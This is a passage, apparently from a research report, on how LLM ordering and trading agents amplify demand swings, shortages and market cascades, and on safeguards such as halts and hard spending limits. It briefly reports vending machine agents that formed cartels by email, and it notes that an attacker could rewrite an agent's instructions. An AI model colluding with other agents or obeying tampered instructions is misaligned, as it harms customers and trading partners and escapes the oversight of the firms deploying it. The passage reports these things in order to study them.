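The bound comes from the formula for a single order, which Chen, Drezner and colleagues derive in *The Bullwhip Effect*, a companion chapter. A firm with no safety stock orders (1 + L/p) times the latest week's demand, minus L/p times the demand of the week that has just dropped out of the average. The variance of that order is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² times the variance of demand. With L = 2 and p = 5, this is 1.4² + 0.4², or 2.12. A firm that also adjusts a safety stock has a higher ratio, so the formula gives a minimum. (The model lets firms return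 unwanted goods for free, but simulations suggest that this makes little difference.)

If each firm sees only the orders from the firm below it, the ratios multiply, and after four stages the minimum is 2.12⁴, or about 20. If every firm sees what customers buy, the values of L instead add up to 8 for the factory, and the ratio is 1 + 16/5 + 128/25, or about 9. Sharing the data cuts the amplification by more than half but doesn't remove it, because every firm still changes its target whenever the average moves.

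A longer average can help even more, as the minimum ratios for L = 2 show.

| Weeks in the average (p) | One stage | Four stages, orders only | Four stages, shared demand data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.12 | 20 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

With a 20-week average, sharing data makes almost no difference. The drawback of such a long average is that firms take 20 weeks to adjust fully to a real change in demand. Slower deliveries increase the amplification. With two full weeks in transit, L is 3, and the minimum amplification for a five-week average is 2.92 per stage and about 73 after four stages.

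A firm that never changed its target would order exactly what it sold, and its ratio would be 1. But after a lasting rise in sales, more of that fixed total would be in transit and less on the shelf. Sterman argues that some amplification is therefore unavoidable for a firm that wants to restore its shelf stock, because it must order more than it sells for a while. In Sterman's simulation of a manufacturer, a 20% rise in customer orders raised production starts by 42% at their peak.

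Many people don't expect output to overshoot orders. When researchers asked 225 graduate students at MIT to sketch a factory's output after a lasting 10% rise in orders, only 44% drew output rising above orders at any point.

### Players who forget what they have ordered

Human players do far worse than the rule in the table. Sterman (1989), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, studied their decisions in the Beer Game and found that first-time players' costs were typically 10 times the lowest possible. Sterman then tested whether a simple formula could reproduce the players' orders:

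order = expected demand + a × (target − stock − b × goods on order), or zero if that is negative

Here *a* is the share of the gap that a player tries to close each week, and *b* is the share of goods on order that the player counts. For a careful player, *b* is 1, because a case arriving next week fills the gap just as well as a case on the shelf.

The formula explained 71% of the variation in the orders of 44 players. Their average b was only 0.34, and for a third of them it was indistinguishable from zero. Suppose a player is 10 cases short, tries to close the whole gap every week and waits three weeks for deliveries. With a b of 1, the player orders 10 extra cases once. With a b of 0.34, the player orders 10, then 6.6, then 4.4, or 21 in all before the first delivery arrives. With a b of zero, the total is 30. When the surplus arrives, players often order nothing for weeks.

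In a 1987 draft of the study, Sterman compares this to ordering another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first one hasn't come. Most players blamed outside events for the swings, although customer demand had changed only once.

The undercounting matters most when firms have no reason to forecast. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told players how customer demand would vary. A player who knows the long-run average can keep a fixed target, which by the theory above gives a ratio of 1. The bullwhip effect still appeared, and Long and colleagues report that Croson and Donohue attributed part of it to players undercounting goods on order.

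### Language models that undercount too

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, repeated the known-demand version with LLM agents. Weekly demand was equally likely to be any whole number from zero to eight. They ran each combination of models 32 times, for 20 simulated weeks each time. Order swings grew up the chain in every combination. Like the human players, the agents gave goods on order less weight than goods in stock.

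Customer demand in this game has a variance of about 6.7. The median variance of orders was 18.7 when DeepSeek-V3 ran all four firms. With DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at more length before it answers, it was 12.3, still nearly double the variance of demand. When the agents could see one another's stocks and backlogs, the medians fell to 11.1 and 9.5 respectively. Sharing this information also reduced the variance for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, but by less.

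When Jiang and colleagues gave a stronger model to just one firm (the wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer), that firm's costs fell but the supply chain's total cost rose. The stronger agent served its own interest better, but it still saw only its neighbors' distorted orders. A firm that tests an ordering agent only against the firm's own costs could therefore adopt one that harms its trading partners.

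LLM agents reproduce human behavior imperfectly in these games. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) tested LLMs in nine operations experiments, including Croson and Donohue's. The models usually reproduced the direction of an effect but often did not reproduce how widely people's answers varied. Some human teams do extremely badly in the Beer Game, and a simulation with LLMs would probably underestimate how often that happens.

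### Costs below those of student teams

Long and colleagues compared LLM agents with students at Georgia Tech who had played under the same conditions. In the best setting, the agents' average cost was 80% below the students' average. The model was a small one from the Qwen family, with access to current customer demand and a limit on spending. (The text of the paper names it as Qwen-3 4B, but the cost table behind the 80% lists Qwen2.5 3B.)

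The comparison depends heavily on a few bad games. The student average of $3,207 comes from 11 teams whose costs ranged from $696 to $8,785, after the researchers excluded one team that had run up $208,920. The median team spent $1,735. The best agents averaged $652, which is 62% below the median team and only slightly below the best one. GPT-5 mini without any help averaged $2,142, which is 33% less than the average team but 23% more than the median one. Good agents seem to avoid the very high costs that some student teams run up, and the best agents seem to play about as well as the best students.

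Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini lowered costs by 70%, more than any other single change to agents using either model. Giving the GPT-4o mini agents detailed demand data lowered costs almost as much.

The wording of the goal also affected costs. When Long and colleagues replaced "minimize total costs" with an instruction to minimize the weighted average of backlog and holding costs, costs fell by 44% for GPT-4o mini. Their table shows that costs rose by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for Qwen, although they describe the effect on more advanced models as negligible.

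### Different orders from identical runs

Average costs don't show how much the agents' behavior changes between runs. Long and colleagues ran the Qwen agents 30 times with the same customer demand, instructions and starting stocks. The retailer's orders varied little between runs, the wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied most. The differences also grew from week to week.

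The researchers call this the agent bullwhip. The ordinary bullwhip ratio is based on how a firm's orders vary across the weeks of one game, while the agent bullwhip is based on how its orders for the same week vary across many runs. If the retailer orders 7 to 9 cases in week 15 across runs while the factory brews 0 to 40, the chain has an agent bullwhip. It also has one if a single firm's orders vary more between runs in week 20 than in week 10.

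A firm's orders can vary for two reasons, which Long and colleagues separate with a standard formula:

variance of orders = variance due to customer demand + variance due to the agents' own decisions

The decision bullwhip is the growth of the second term up the chain. Holding customer demand at four cases a week isolates this effect. A perfectly steady chain would then keep ordering four cases, but the agents' orders still spread out over time, most of all at the stages far from the customer.

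The mathematics resembles that of the ordinary bullwhip. In a simplified chain, suppose each agent's stock target varies at random with a variance of 1. An unusually high target raises this week's order and lowers the next one, so the retailer's orders have a variance of 2. Every later stage multiplies the variance it receives by at least the same fixed factor that amplifies customer demand, then adds variance from its own decisions. If that factor is about 2, the variance from the agents' decisions grows from 2 at the retailer to at least about 30 at the factory.

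Long and colleagues tried to make the runs more alike by asking the model for 10 answers per order, then 100, and using the most common one. Neither number worked, and using the median answer gave similar results. They conclude that the models lack a stable ordering rule. The models overreact to backlogs and neglect goods on order, and they repeat these errors when asked again.

That can't be the whole explanation, because if every run repeated the same mistake exactly, all the runs would be equally bad. Some variation must survive the vote, and the chain then magnifies it. Two runs that differ by one case in week 3 have different stocks in week 6. From then on the agents are answering different questions, so voting on each answer can't bring the runs back together.

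### Budget limits, shared data and training

A budget limit prevents the worst orders without changing the model. An agent that has run out of beer may try to order a huge amount, and the limit blocks whatever the agent can't pay for. Shared data, by contrast, lets every firm see what customers bought this week. The table gives average costs over 20 weeks.

| Model | No help | Current demand shared | Budget limit | Both |
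|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | $4,383 | $4,351 | not reported |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,765 | $1,608 | $1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $1,559 | $1,235 | $1,063 |
| Qwen | $728 | $678 | $708 | $652 |

More data didn't always help. A five-week history of demand with an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs to $2,171, but more advanced models did worse with it than with the current week's demand alone. Information about other firms' stocks and goods in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip worse, but Jiang and colleagues found that their agents ordered more steadily when they could see stocks and backlogs. The two studies used mostly different models and different demand, so a firm would have to test which data its own agents use well. Firms that share such data must also consider competition law.

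Long and colleagues also retrained the Qwen model by reinforcement learning. In each round, they ran several games with the current model. Training made an order more likely if it led to lower costs than the same firm's orders in the same week of the other games, and less likely if it led to higher costs. All four firms used one shared model, trained on data from all four. During the game, each agent still had information only about its own firm.

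The researchers trained the model on randomly generated demand and tested it on the usual jump from four cases to eight. These results are for 25-week games, with 30 runs each. Variation is the standard deviation divided by the average.

| Qwen agents | Average cost | Variation between runs | Costliest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Budget limit | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
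| Shared retraining | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

The budget limit made the agents about as consistent as retraining did, at almost no expense, though retraining saved more money. But Long and colleagues set the limit at twice total customer demand, which gave the agents a hint about demand that a real firm wouldn't have in advance. They acknowledge that a limit that is too loose gives little protection, and one that is too tight stops a firm from responding to a real surge.

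When each firm retrained its own model on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no retraining. Long and colleagues take this as evidence that training needs cost information from the whole system. But their best version also scored each order by the later costs of the firm that placed it. It differed in that the four firms shared one model and pooled their experience, which may explain its better results. Pooling training records and revealing total costs are different kinds of cooperation. Independent companies would find either difficult, and the experiment doesn't show which one matters.

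### Batches without a reason

Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, built a supply chain game with a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier. Customers want 12 units a period, give or take 3, and an order normally takes three periods to arrive. The firms have no credit, can order at most one truckload of 60 units per period, and lose any sale they can't fill. They may post public messages, but the rules forbid agreements that hurt customers and side deals involving money.

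Amar tested three small models and two fixed rules. The pass-through rule is to order whatever the customer below has just ordered. The base-stock rule resembles the one in the Beer Game example, with a smoothed forecast and a safety stock. Amar ran each model and rule in three 12-period games under normal conditions and three in which a fire stopped the supplier's production for three periods. The table gives average bullwhip ratios, with the fire games after the slash.

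| Agents | Retailer | Supplier | Share of orders that were zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through rule | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.7 / 6.6 | 0% / 6% |
| Base-stock rule | 5.8 / 7.1 | 40.9 / 119.8 | 17% / 17% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 / 24.7 | 130.4 / 178.9 | 47% / 39% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 / 8.0 | 52.4 / 110.1 | 15% / 19% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 / 12.1 | 13.1 / 85.4 | 60% / 52% |

The models' ratios ranged from 7 to 25 at the retailer and from 13 to 179 at the supplier. Every model filled at least 94% of customer demand in every game, so customers were barely affected. The firms bore the costs, and their combined result was usually worse than under the fixed rules.

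DeepSeek and Luna amplified demand swings largely by letting their stock run down and then refilling it in bursts. In one typical game, Luna's retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. A real shop might order in batches to save on delivery charges, but the game has no fixed cost per order. GLM rarely skipped an order, so its amplification must have had other causes.

The pass-through rule had the lowest ratios and never left a customer unserved. It works well here because demand has a steady average and the firms start with two periods of stock. After a lasting rise in demand, a firm using it would never rebuild its stock.

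None of the agents proposed a side deal, unlike the vending machine agents that formed cartels by email. Most of their messages shared orders, stocks or forecasts, which the rules allowed. This is weak evidence that such agents are honest, because Amar used a list of keywords to find suspicious messages, the game gave agents no way to pay one another, and the agents were told that the organizer recorded violations. The messages didn't prevent the bullwhip effect, and it is unclear whether they reduced it because there was no comparison group without a message board.

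### How many runs a claim needs

Some of Amar's first results were artefacts. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls failed, mostly because the answer exceeded a length limit, and the game recorded each failure as an order of zero. This made the orders look more erratic than the agent's decisions were. Amar then fixed the software and reran the DeepSeek and Luna games.

Luna's fire games had no failed calls in either round, and customer demand was the same both times. The retailer's ratios were similar in both rounds, but the supplier's ratio in one game rose from 8.0 to 134.2, a 17-fold increase, and the factory's ratio in another rose from 6.9 to 113.4. Long and colleagues use the term "agent bullwhip" for this pattern of small differences near the customer and huge ones upstream. The differences between rounds also changed the conclusions about the fire, which seemed to multiply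 the factory's ratio by about six in the second round but had made almost no difference in the first, although some of the first-round games without a fire had failed calls.

Amar concludes that claims about how a model responds to a disruption need many more than three games, but doesn't give a number. Luna's six fire games allow a rough estimate. The supplier's ratio averaged 61, with a standard deviation of 54. An average over three such games has a margin of error of about 61 either way, as large as the average. Measuring the average to within 20% would take about 75 games. Comparing two conditions, with the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference, would take about 12 games per condition if the fire changed the ratio by 61, and about 50 if it changed the ratio by 30. Because these figures rest on only six games, they are better used as order-of-magnitude estimates than as targets.

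Costs vary less than bullwhip ratios, so Long and colleagues' 30 runs are enough to measure average costs to within 10% to 20%, but too few to establish how bad a rare failure could be. If one run in 100 goes disastrously wrong, a set of 30 runs will include no such failure about three times out of four. A firm that wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one needs about 300 runs.

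## How shortages and failures spread between firms

Unlike the suppliers in the Beer Game, most real suppliers have many customers. When they can't fill every order, they need a rule for dividing what they have, and that rule affects how much customers order.

### Dividing up a scarce product

Suppose a supplier has 100 units, two buyers need 60 each, and the supplier shares the units in proportion to orders. If both buyers order 60, each gets 50. If one orders 90 and the other 60, the first gets the 60 it needs and the second gets 40. If both order 90, each gets 50 again, but the supplier now sees orders for 180 units when the buyers need only 120.

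Orders can rise beyond 90. A buyer gets 60 units only if it orders one and a half times as much as the other buyer. If one orders 90, the other's best order is 135, and the first buyer's best reply is about 203. *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* (Lariviere and Cachon, 1999) shows that proportional sharing may have no Nash equilibrium, meaning no stable set of orders. A buyer can then justify any order above its real need, however large.

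Uniform allocation removes this incentive. The supplier sets aside an equal share for each buyer, and whatever one buyer doesn't want goes to the others. In the example, each buyer gets 50 units whether it orders 60 or 600. Lariviere and Cachon showed that this rule always has exactly one equilibrium, in which every buyer orders what it needs.

But an equal split ignores how much each buyer would earn from the goods. If one buyer makes $10 a unit and the other $1, the two would earn more in total if the first got its full 60. A second paper by the same researchers, *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999), proved that no rule that makes buyers order honestly can also maximize their total profit. It also found that inflated orders may help by leading the supplier to build more capacity.

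Carmakers often use a third rule, turn-and-earn, which gives dealers cars according to their past sales. Lariviere and Cachon studied it in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales*. A dealer gains nothing by exaggerating this month's order, but it can increase its later allocations by selling more now. It might discount cars in a quiet month to qualify for more in a busy one.

### Looking for double orders

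The standard example of inflated orders is Cisco, a maker of network equipment, which wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory in 2001. During the dot-com boom, some customers who faced long waits had ordered the same equipment from more than one supplier, and those orders vanished when the boom ended. Double orders account for only part of the write-off, because real demand also fell sharply.

Memory chips went through a similar cycle after the pandemic. Electronics companies and carmakers built up large stocks during the shortage, then used them up instead of buying more. Nanya Technology, a Taiwanese memory maker, lost money for more than ten quarters in a row, according to Nikkei Asia's *Rampant AI demand throws the memory chip market into turmoil*. Samsung and then SK Hynix cut production, and cuts continued throughout 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron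 team up to block memory hoarding*. The slump also reached the chipmakers' suppliers. Lam Research, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, described an unprecedented drop in orders, according to Fortune's *Memory chip sector suffering rout despite vows to escape boom bust cycle* (2023).

A new shortage began in 2025 as companies built data centers for AI. Suppliers of DRAM, the main type of memory in computers and phones, had 13 to 17 weeks of stock in late 2024 and only two to four weeks by October 2025, according to Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis* (2025). That month, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta told the chipmaker Micron that they would take as much as it could deliver at any price. A supplier can't judge from such an order how much the customer needs. A seller in Beijing told Reuters that she had hoarded 20,000 units in the hope of higher prices.

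Chipmakers worry about double orders. Miin Wu, who runs the memory maker Macronix, told Nikkei Asia that some customers order from several suppliers whenever supply is tight. In January 2026, the three largest memory makers were asking buyers to disclose their end customers and order volumes, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026).

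But none of these reports measures how many orders were duplicates. Samsung said in early 2026 that it could fill only 70% of its DRAM orders, according to PC Gamer's *Memory crisis and sky high DRAM prices could run past 2028*. If customers had ordered 43% more than they needed, Samsung could have filled 70% of orders and still met every real need. Rising prices and falling stocks don't show how much of the shortage is real, because hoarding also causes both. The best evidence that much of it is real comes from the large cloud companies, whose spending on AI servers Morgan Stanley expected to more than double between 2024 and 2026.

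Mass cancellations once supply recovers would be better evidence of double ordering, but they may be years away. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported in October that industry sources expected the leading makers' supply to shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two to three quarters. The chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, thinks supply and demand are unlikely to balance before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*).

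### Firms that never dealt with the failed supplier

A shortage can also start with a fire, a strike or an earthquake. If an engine plant closes, the car plant it supplies has to stop. The car plant then stops buying tires, so the tire maker loses sales even though it has never done business with the engine plant. In 1998, strikes at two General Motors parts plants shut down 100 other parts plants and 26 assembly plants and cut the company's earnings by $2.83 billion, according to a study cited in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020).

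The earthquake that struck Japan in March 2011 let researchers measure this effect across a whole economy. In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used a credit agency's records of who supplied whom, covering about half of all Japanese firms, to compare firms linked to the disaster area with firms further away in the supply network. In the year after the earthquake, sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower for firms with a supplier in the area and 2.8 points lower for those firms' customers. The damage also spread from customers to suppliers. Growth was 3.1 points lower for firms with a customer in the area and 2.1 points lower for those firms' suppliers.

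The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output, and their own slowdown would have lowered national growth by about 0.1 percentage points. Carvalho and colleagues used a model of the economy to estimate that the disaster lowered growth by 0.47 points in total, and would have lowered it by 0.21 if firms in the disaster area had had no supply links to the rest of the country. By that estimate, the links caused more than half of the damage. The estimate depends on how easily firms in the model can replace missing inputs, whereas the sales figures come from the firms' records.

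### A cliff in long supply chains

Firms protect themselves by having more than one supplier for each part. Elliott and colleagues studied how well this works when the suppliers also depend on suppliers. In their model, a firm needs *m* essential inputs and has *n* possible suppliers for each. Each supply link works with probability *x*. If a share *r* of the suppliers can produce, the share of their customers that can produce is

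(1 − (1 − x × r)ⁿ)ᵐ

For example, suppose firms need two inputs, have two suppliers for each, and can rely on each link 90% of the time. If all the suppliers can produce, both links for an input fail 1% of the time, so a firm can get that input 99% of the time and both inputs 98% of the time. At the next stage, the suppliers are themselves only 98% reliable, so a firm can get both inputs about 97% of the time, and the rate stays near 97% at later stages. The table applies the formula to weaker links.

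| Chance that each link works | Firms producing after 5 stages | After 15 stages | In an endless chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 90% | 87% | 86% |
| 84% | 87% | 81% | 0% |
| 80% | 74% | under 1% | 0% |

In an endless chain, output collapses when the chance that a link works falls below 27/32, or about 84.4%. Just above that point, backup suppliers keep 79% of firms running. Just below it, each stage is a little less reliable than the one before, until almost no firm can produce. In a chain of realistic length, output falls steeply but not all at once. With 15 stages, lowering the chance that a link works from 85% to 84% does little harm, but lowering it to 80% stops nearly all production.

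Elliott and colleagues also explain why firms might end up near the cliff. Reliable supply links cost money, and a firm that pays for them also helps its customers and their customers, who don't pay it for the benefit. The researchers proved that in networks where firms need at least three inputs, firms' own choices leave the whole network at the cliff over a range of costs. A planner would never choose that position, because a little more spending there protects a great deal of output.

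A network at the cliff withstands isolated fires and strikes well, because the formula already accounts for them. A shock that slightly weakens every link, such as tighter credit, is more dangerous. A faulty update to an ordering model that many firms share might have the same effect, though this is conjecture. The network model assumes that firms can't strengthen their links or find new suppliers after the shock, so it describes the first weeks of a disruption better than the following year.

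### Language models and typhoon warnings

Unlike earthquakes, typhoons can be forecast, so firms have several days to prepare. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tests whether LLM agents prepare sensibly. The paper's version of the Beer Game has a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and an overseas factory, with a port between the factory and the importer. Customers buy four units a day on average.

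On day 11, all four firms read that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. The port then either stays open or closes from day 17 to day 19. An order takes four days to arrive, so the importer's extra orders will arrive before a closure only if it places them on day 11 or 12.

The benchmark was a fixed rule in which only the importer builds up extra stock. The importer would lose about 12 units in a three-day closure, so when the chance of a closure is 50%, it raises its stock target by 6. Joo and colleagues compared this rule with four chains, each run by copies of a single model, over 10 sequences of customer demand. The table compares each chain with the same chain without warnings. For scale, the fixed rule's total cost was 593 when there were no warnings and the port stayed open.

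| Chain | Extra units ordered, days 11–15 | Of these, by retailer and wholesaler | Cost change, port closes | Cost change, storm turns away | Average cost change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 14 | 0 | −25 | +20 | −2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 13 | 2 | +10 | +28 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 26 | 8 | +6 | +43 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 16 | +68 | +55 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33 | 12 | +204 | +144 | +169 |

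The order columns and the "port closes" column cover runs where the update correctly pointed toward the port. On average, even correct warnings didn't lower costs for any LLM chain. Opus and Sonnet paid more with warnings in all 10 demand sequences, while Terra's and Sol's average cost increases were small enough to be due to chance.

The agents responded late to the update. When the chance of closure fell to 30%, the fixed-rule chain ordered about 2 units less than normal that day. Terra ordered about the normal amount, and the other three LLM chains still ordered more than normal, by 5 units in Sonnet's case. By then, the firms had placed most of their extra orders and couldn't cancel them. After the port was declared open, the LLM chains carried 1.3 to 3.8 times as much surplus stock as the fixed-rule chain.

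Much of the harm depended on which firms stocked up. In 1,000 simulated demand sequences with fixed rules, adding stock only at the importer lowered average costs by about 1% when the extra stock equaled half the expected shortage, and made almost no difference when it equaled the full shortage. When all four firms added the full amount, costs rose by about 10% because the retailer and wholesaler drained the importer's stock just before the port closed, leaving it unable to fill later orders. The LLM retailers and wholesalers made the same mistake, even though their instructions described where the port was and asked them to minimize the cost of the whole chain.

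Sonnet's chain lost the most because its agents gave little weight to goods that were on order but hadn't arrived. They weighted those goods at most 27% as heavily as goods in stock, compared with 47% to 90% for the other models and 34% for Sterman's human players. Sonnet's wholesaler kept ordering from an importer that couldn't restock, and the importer's backlog tripled.

Farther up the chain, the factories made 7 to 16 extra units in response to a warning that pointed toward the port. But in three of the four LLM chains, orders swung less than customer demand at every firm. Only Sonnet's importer and factory had bullwhip ratios above 1 (about 1.5 and 1.4). Most of the losses therefore came from too much stock, or stock in the wrong place, rather than from growing order swings.

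The potential benefit was also small, since even the best fixed rule saved only about 1%. Joo and colleagues used one set of instructions and a low reasoning setting. They didn't give the warnings to human players, so the results can't show whether people would do better.

### When every buyer reads the same alert

Each firm in the typhoon game had only one customer. With many customers, a warning could create a shortage by itself. Suppose ten hospitals each use 10 units of a drug a week, and the manufacturer makes 100 units a week and has 30 in stock. A regulator warns of a possible disruption, and each hospital's ordering agent asks for 15 units. The manufacturer has 130 units to fill orders for 150, so each hospital gets 13. That is more than a hospital uses in a week, but its agent sees an order only partly filled, which seems to confirm the warning. If the agents respond by ordering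 more to get a larger share, orders can climb as they did between the two buyers at the start of this section, although the factory's output hasn't fallen.

The timing of the orders matters as much as their size. If only two hospitals reacted each week, the stock would cover their extra orders for three weeks, and the manufacturer could use that time to raise output. Agents that share a model and read the same alert are more likely to react at the same time.

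*ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) simulated shortage alerts with LLM agents playing the US drug regulator, competing manufacturers and a single buyer for a group of hospitals. When the regulator warned of possible shortages instead of waiting for confirmed ones, the buyer's stockpiling rose from 7.7% to 16.9%, while total supply hardly changed. Extra stock cost the buyer less than running out would have. The manufacturers were reluctant to increase production because they weren't sure the demand would last.

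In simulations of past shortages that began when a manufacturer discontinued a product, the shortages lasted 19.1% longer than the real ones when the regulator issued no alerts, compared with 4.5% longer when it issued them. Without a trusted signal, manufacturers added capacity more slowly, and the buyer still stockpiled once deliveries fell short.

The result on early warnings is the weaker of the two. It comes from a different set of past shortages, which the simulation reproduced poorly. The simulated shortages ended about a third sooner than the real ones did. The simulation also had only one buyer, so it couldn't represent hospitals competing for the same stock.

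Nobody has yet traced a real supply-chain cascade to interacting AI agents. AI data centers created much of the demand behind the memory-chip shortage, but the news reports describe human buyers. Reuters reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent sent executives to Samsung and SK Hynix to lobby for chips.

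## Safeguards and what they cost

An exchange can interrupt a cascade by halting trading, and a firm can cap what its agent may buy or lose. Platforms can make a large population of agents less alike, and supervisors can watch for dangers that no single firm would notice. Most safeguards target either collusion or cascades, and some that reduce one make the other worse.

### Trading halts

US exchanges stop all stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. At 20% they close for the day. Individual stocks have their own rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, which regulators introduced after the Flash Crash. Wang and Saxena copied its five-minute pause in their simulation.

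A trading halt gives buyers time to arrive before the next forced sale. The best evidence that this can work is CME's five-second pause in 2010, after which the price recovered even though the large selling program was still running. A halt helps less if the pressure to sell outlasts it, because a trader with a margin call must still meet it when trading resumes.

Halts can also speed up selling. Suppose the index is down 6% and a fund plans to sell over the next hour. If the fund expects a halt at 7%, it may sell everything now in case trading stops before it finishes, and its sales push the index closer to the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) shows in a theoretical model that traders who sell early for this reason can make prices more volatile than they would be without the rule.

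China's stock market appears to have shown a magnet effect in January 2016. A new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the main index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On January 7, the fall reached 7% about two minutes after the pause ended, and the whole trading day lasted less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the rule that night, after four trading days.

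The US halts of March 2020 went better. The S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold on four days that month, and a working group of exchanges and trading firms later found little sign of a rush to sell beforehand. One likely reason is that the US thresholds are six or seven percentage points apart. China's were only two points apart, so traders returning from the first pause risked being locked in until the next day if prices fell slightly further. But neither episode isolates the effect of the rule, because prices near a threshold have already fallen a long way and selling would probably be heavy even without a halt.

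Wang and Saxena's simulated agents reacted to news and prices but didn't anticipate the trading pause, so their test could not have detected a magnet effect. Real agents could anticipate a pause because exchanges publish the thresholds that trigger it.

Halting single stocks can also disrupt trading in the funds that hold them. On August 24, 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds. Market makers can't easily value a fund when some of its stocks aren't trading, so many withdrew, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

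### Trading in batches

Frequent batch auctions would change how a market works every day, not only in a crisis. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim propose that an exchange collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at one price.

Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. If a market maker is offering shares at $10.01 and news raises their value to $10.05, the market maker races to cancel the offer while many fast traders race to accept it. One of the traders usually wins, and the market maker loses 4 cents a share. Because of these losses, it offers fewer shares or charges more for them. In a batch auction, the market maker has until the end of the interval to cancel, and traders who want the outdated offer must outbid one another.

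The three researchers compared the E-Mini with a fund that follows the same index. Brief price gaps between the two typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Firms had spent heavily on speed, but the profit from trading on a gap hardly changed. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) used message records from the London Stock Exchange to estimate that ending these races to trade first would lower investors' cost of trading by 17%.

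If market makers offer more shares as a result, each forced sale moves the price less, which lowers g, the further fall that each unit of fall causes. Batching doesn't prevent the forced sales themselves. In the order book from the first section, selling 1,500 shares pushes the price to $9.95 whether they trade one by one or all together. Wang and Saxena's agents took about four minutes to sell after the false headline, so their selling would have continued through more than 2,000 auctions.

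Batching is also unlikely to prevent learned collusion. The market in Dou and colleagues' simulations already worked much like a batch auction, with one price per period for all orders. The speculators still colluded because they could see each period's price afterward.

Batch auctions are practical. Taiwan's stock exchange ran them every few seconds for years before it switched to continuous trading in March 2020. But if only one exchange adopts them, it may lose customers who want to trade immediately, and its prices would still react to speed races on other exchanges.

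### Limits that the program can't override

Knight Capital, whose software fault the first section mentioned, had a limit that should have stopped its losses. On August 1, 2012, Knight was using new code for retail customers' orders, but its staff had installed it on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, the new orders switched on a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier. The function kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled them. In 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and $3.15 billion of short positions, and lost more than $460 million.

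According to the 2013 order against Knight by the SEC, the US stock market regulator, the account that collected these positions had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. At the average pace that morning, Knight passed the limit in less than a second. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight's first attempt at a repair removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which spread the fault to them.

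The SEC's market access rule, in force since 2011, was supposed to prevent this. It requires a broker to check every order before it reaches an exchange and to block orders that exceed a credit or capital limit or look like mistakes. The broker has to control these checks itself. Knight paid $12 million, the SEC's first penalty under the rule.

A limit in the broker's software is more reliable than one in an LLM agent's instructions because it works even if the agent misreads the instructions or an attacker rewrites them. Limits of this kind include Robinhood's dedicated accounts, the freeze and loss limit in Wang and Saxena's simulation, and the budget limit on Long and colleagues' ordering agents.

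Such limits prevent or shrink the first shock, but they can make a cascade worse if they stop buyers. During the Flash Crash, many trading firms' systems paused. Each pause protected the firm, but together the pauses removed offers to buy when sellers most needed them.

A limit that blocks only further selling would avoid this problem, but it could trap a customer in a losing position. Wang and Saxena's freeze worked well partly because it applied to the LLM agents and left the simulated value traders free to buy. If firms gave their buying agents the same freeze with the same threshold, the result could be closer to the 2010 flash crash.

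### Varying the agents or varying their rules

Similar agents can be dangerous because their models reach the same conclusions or because they follow the same rules for selling. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated AI-managed portfolios and found that, of the two, only the shared selling rules had much effect on market-wide falls.

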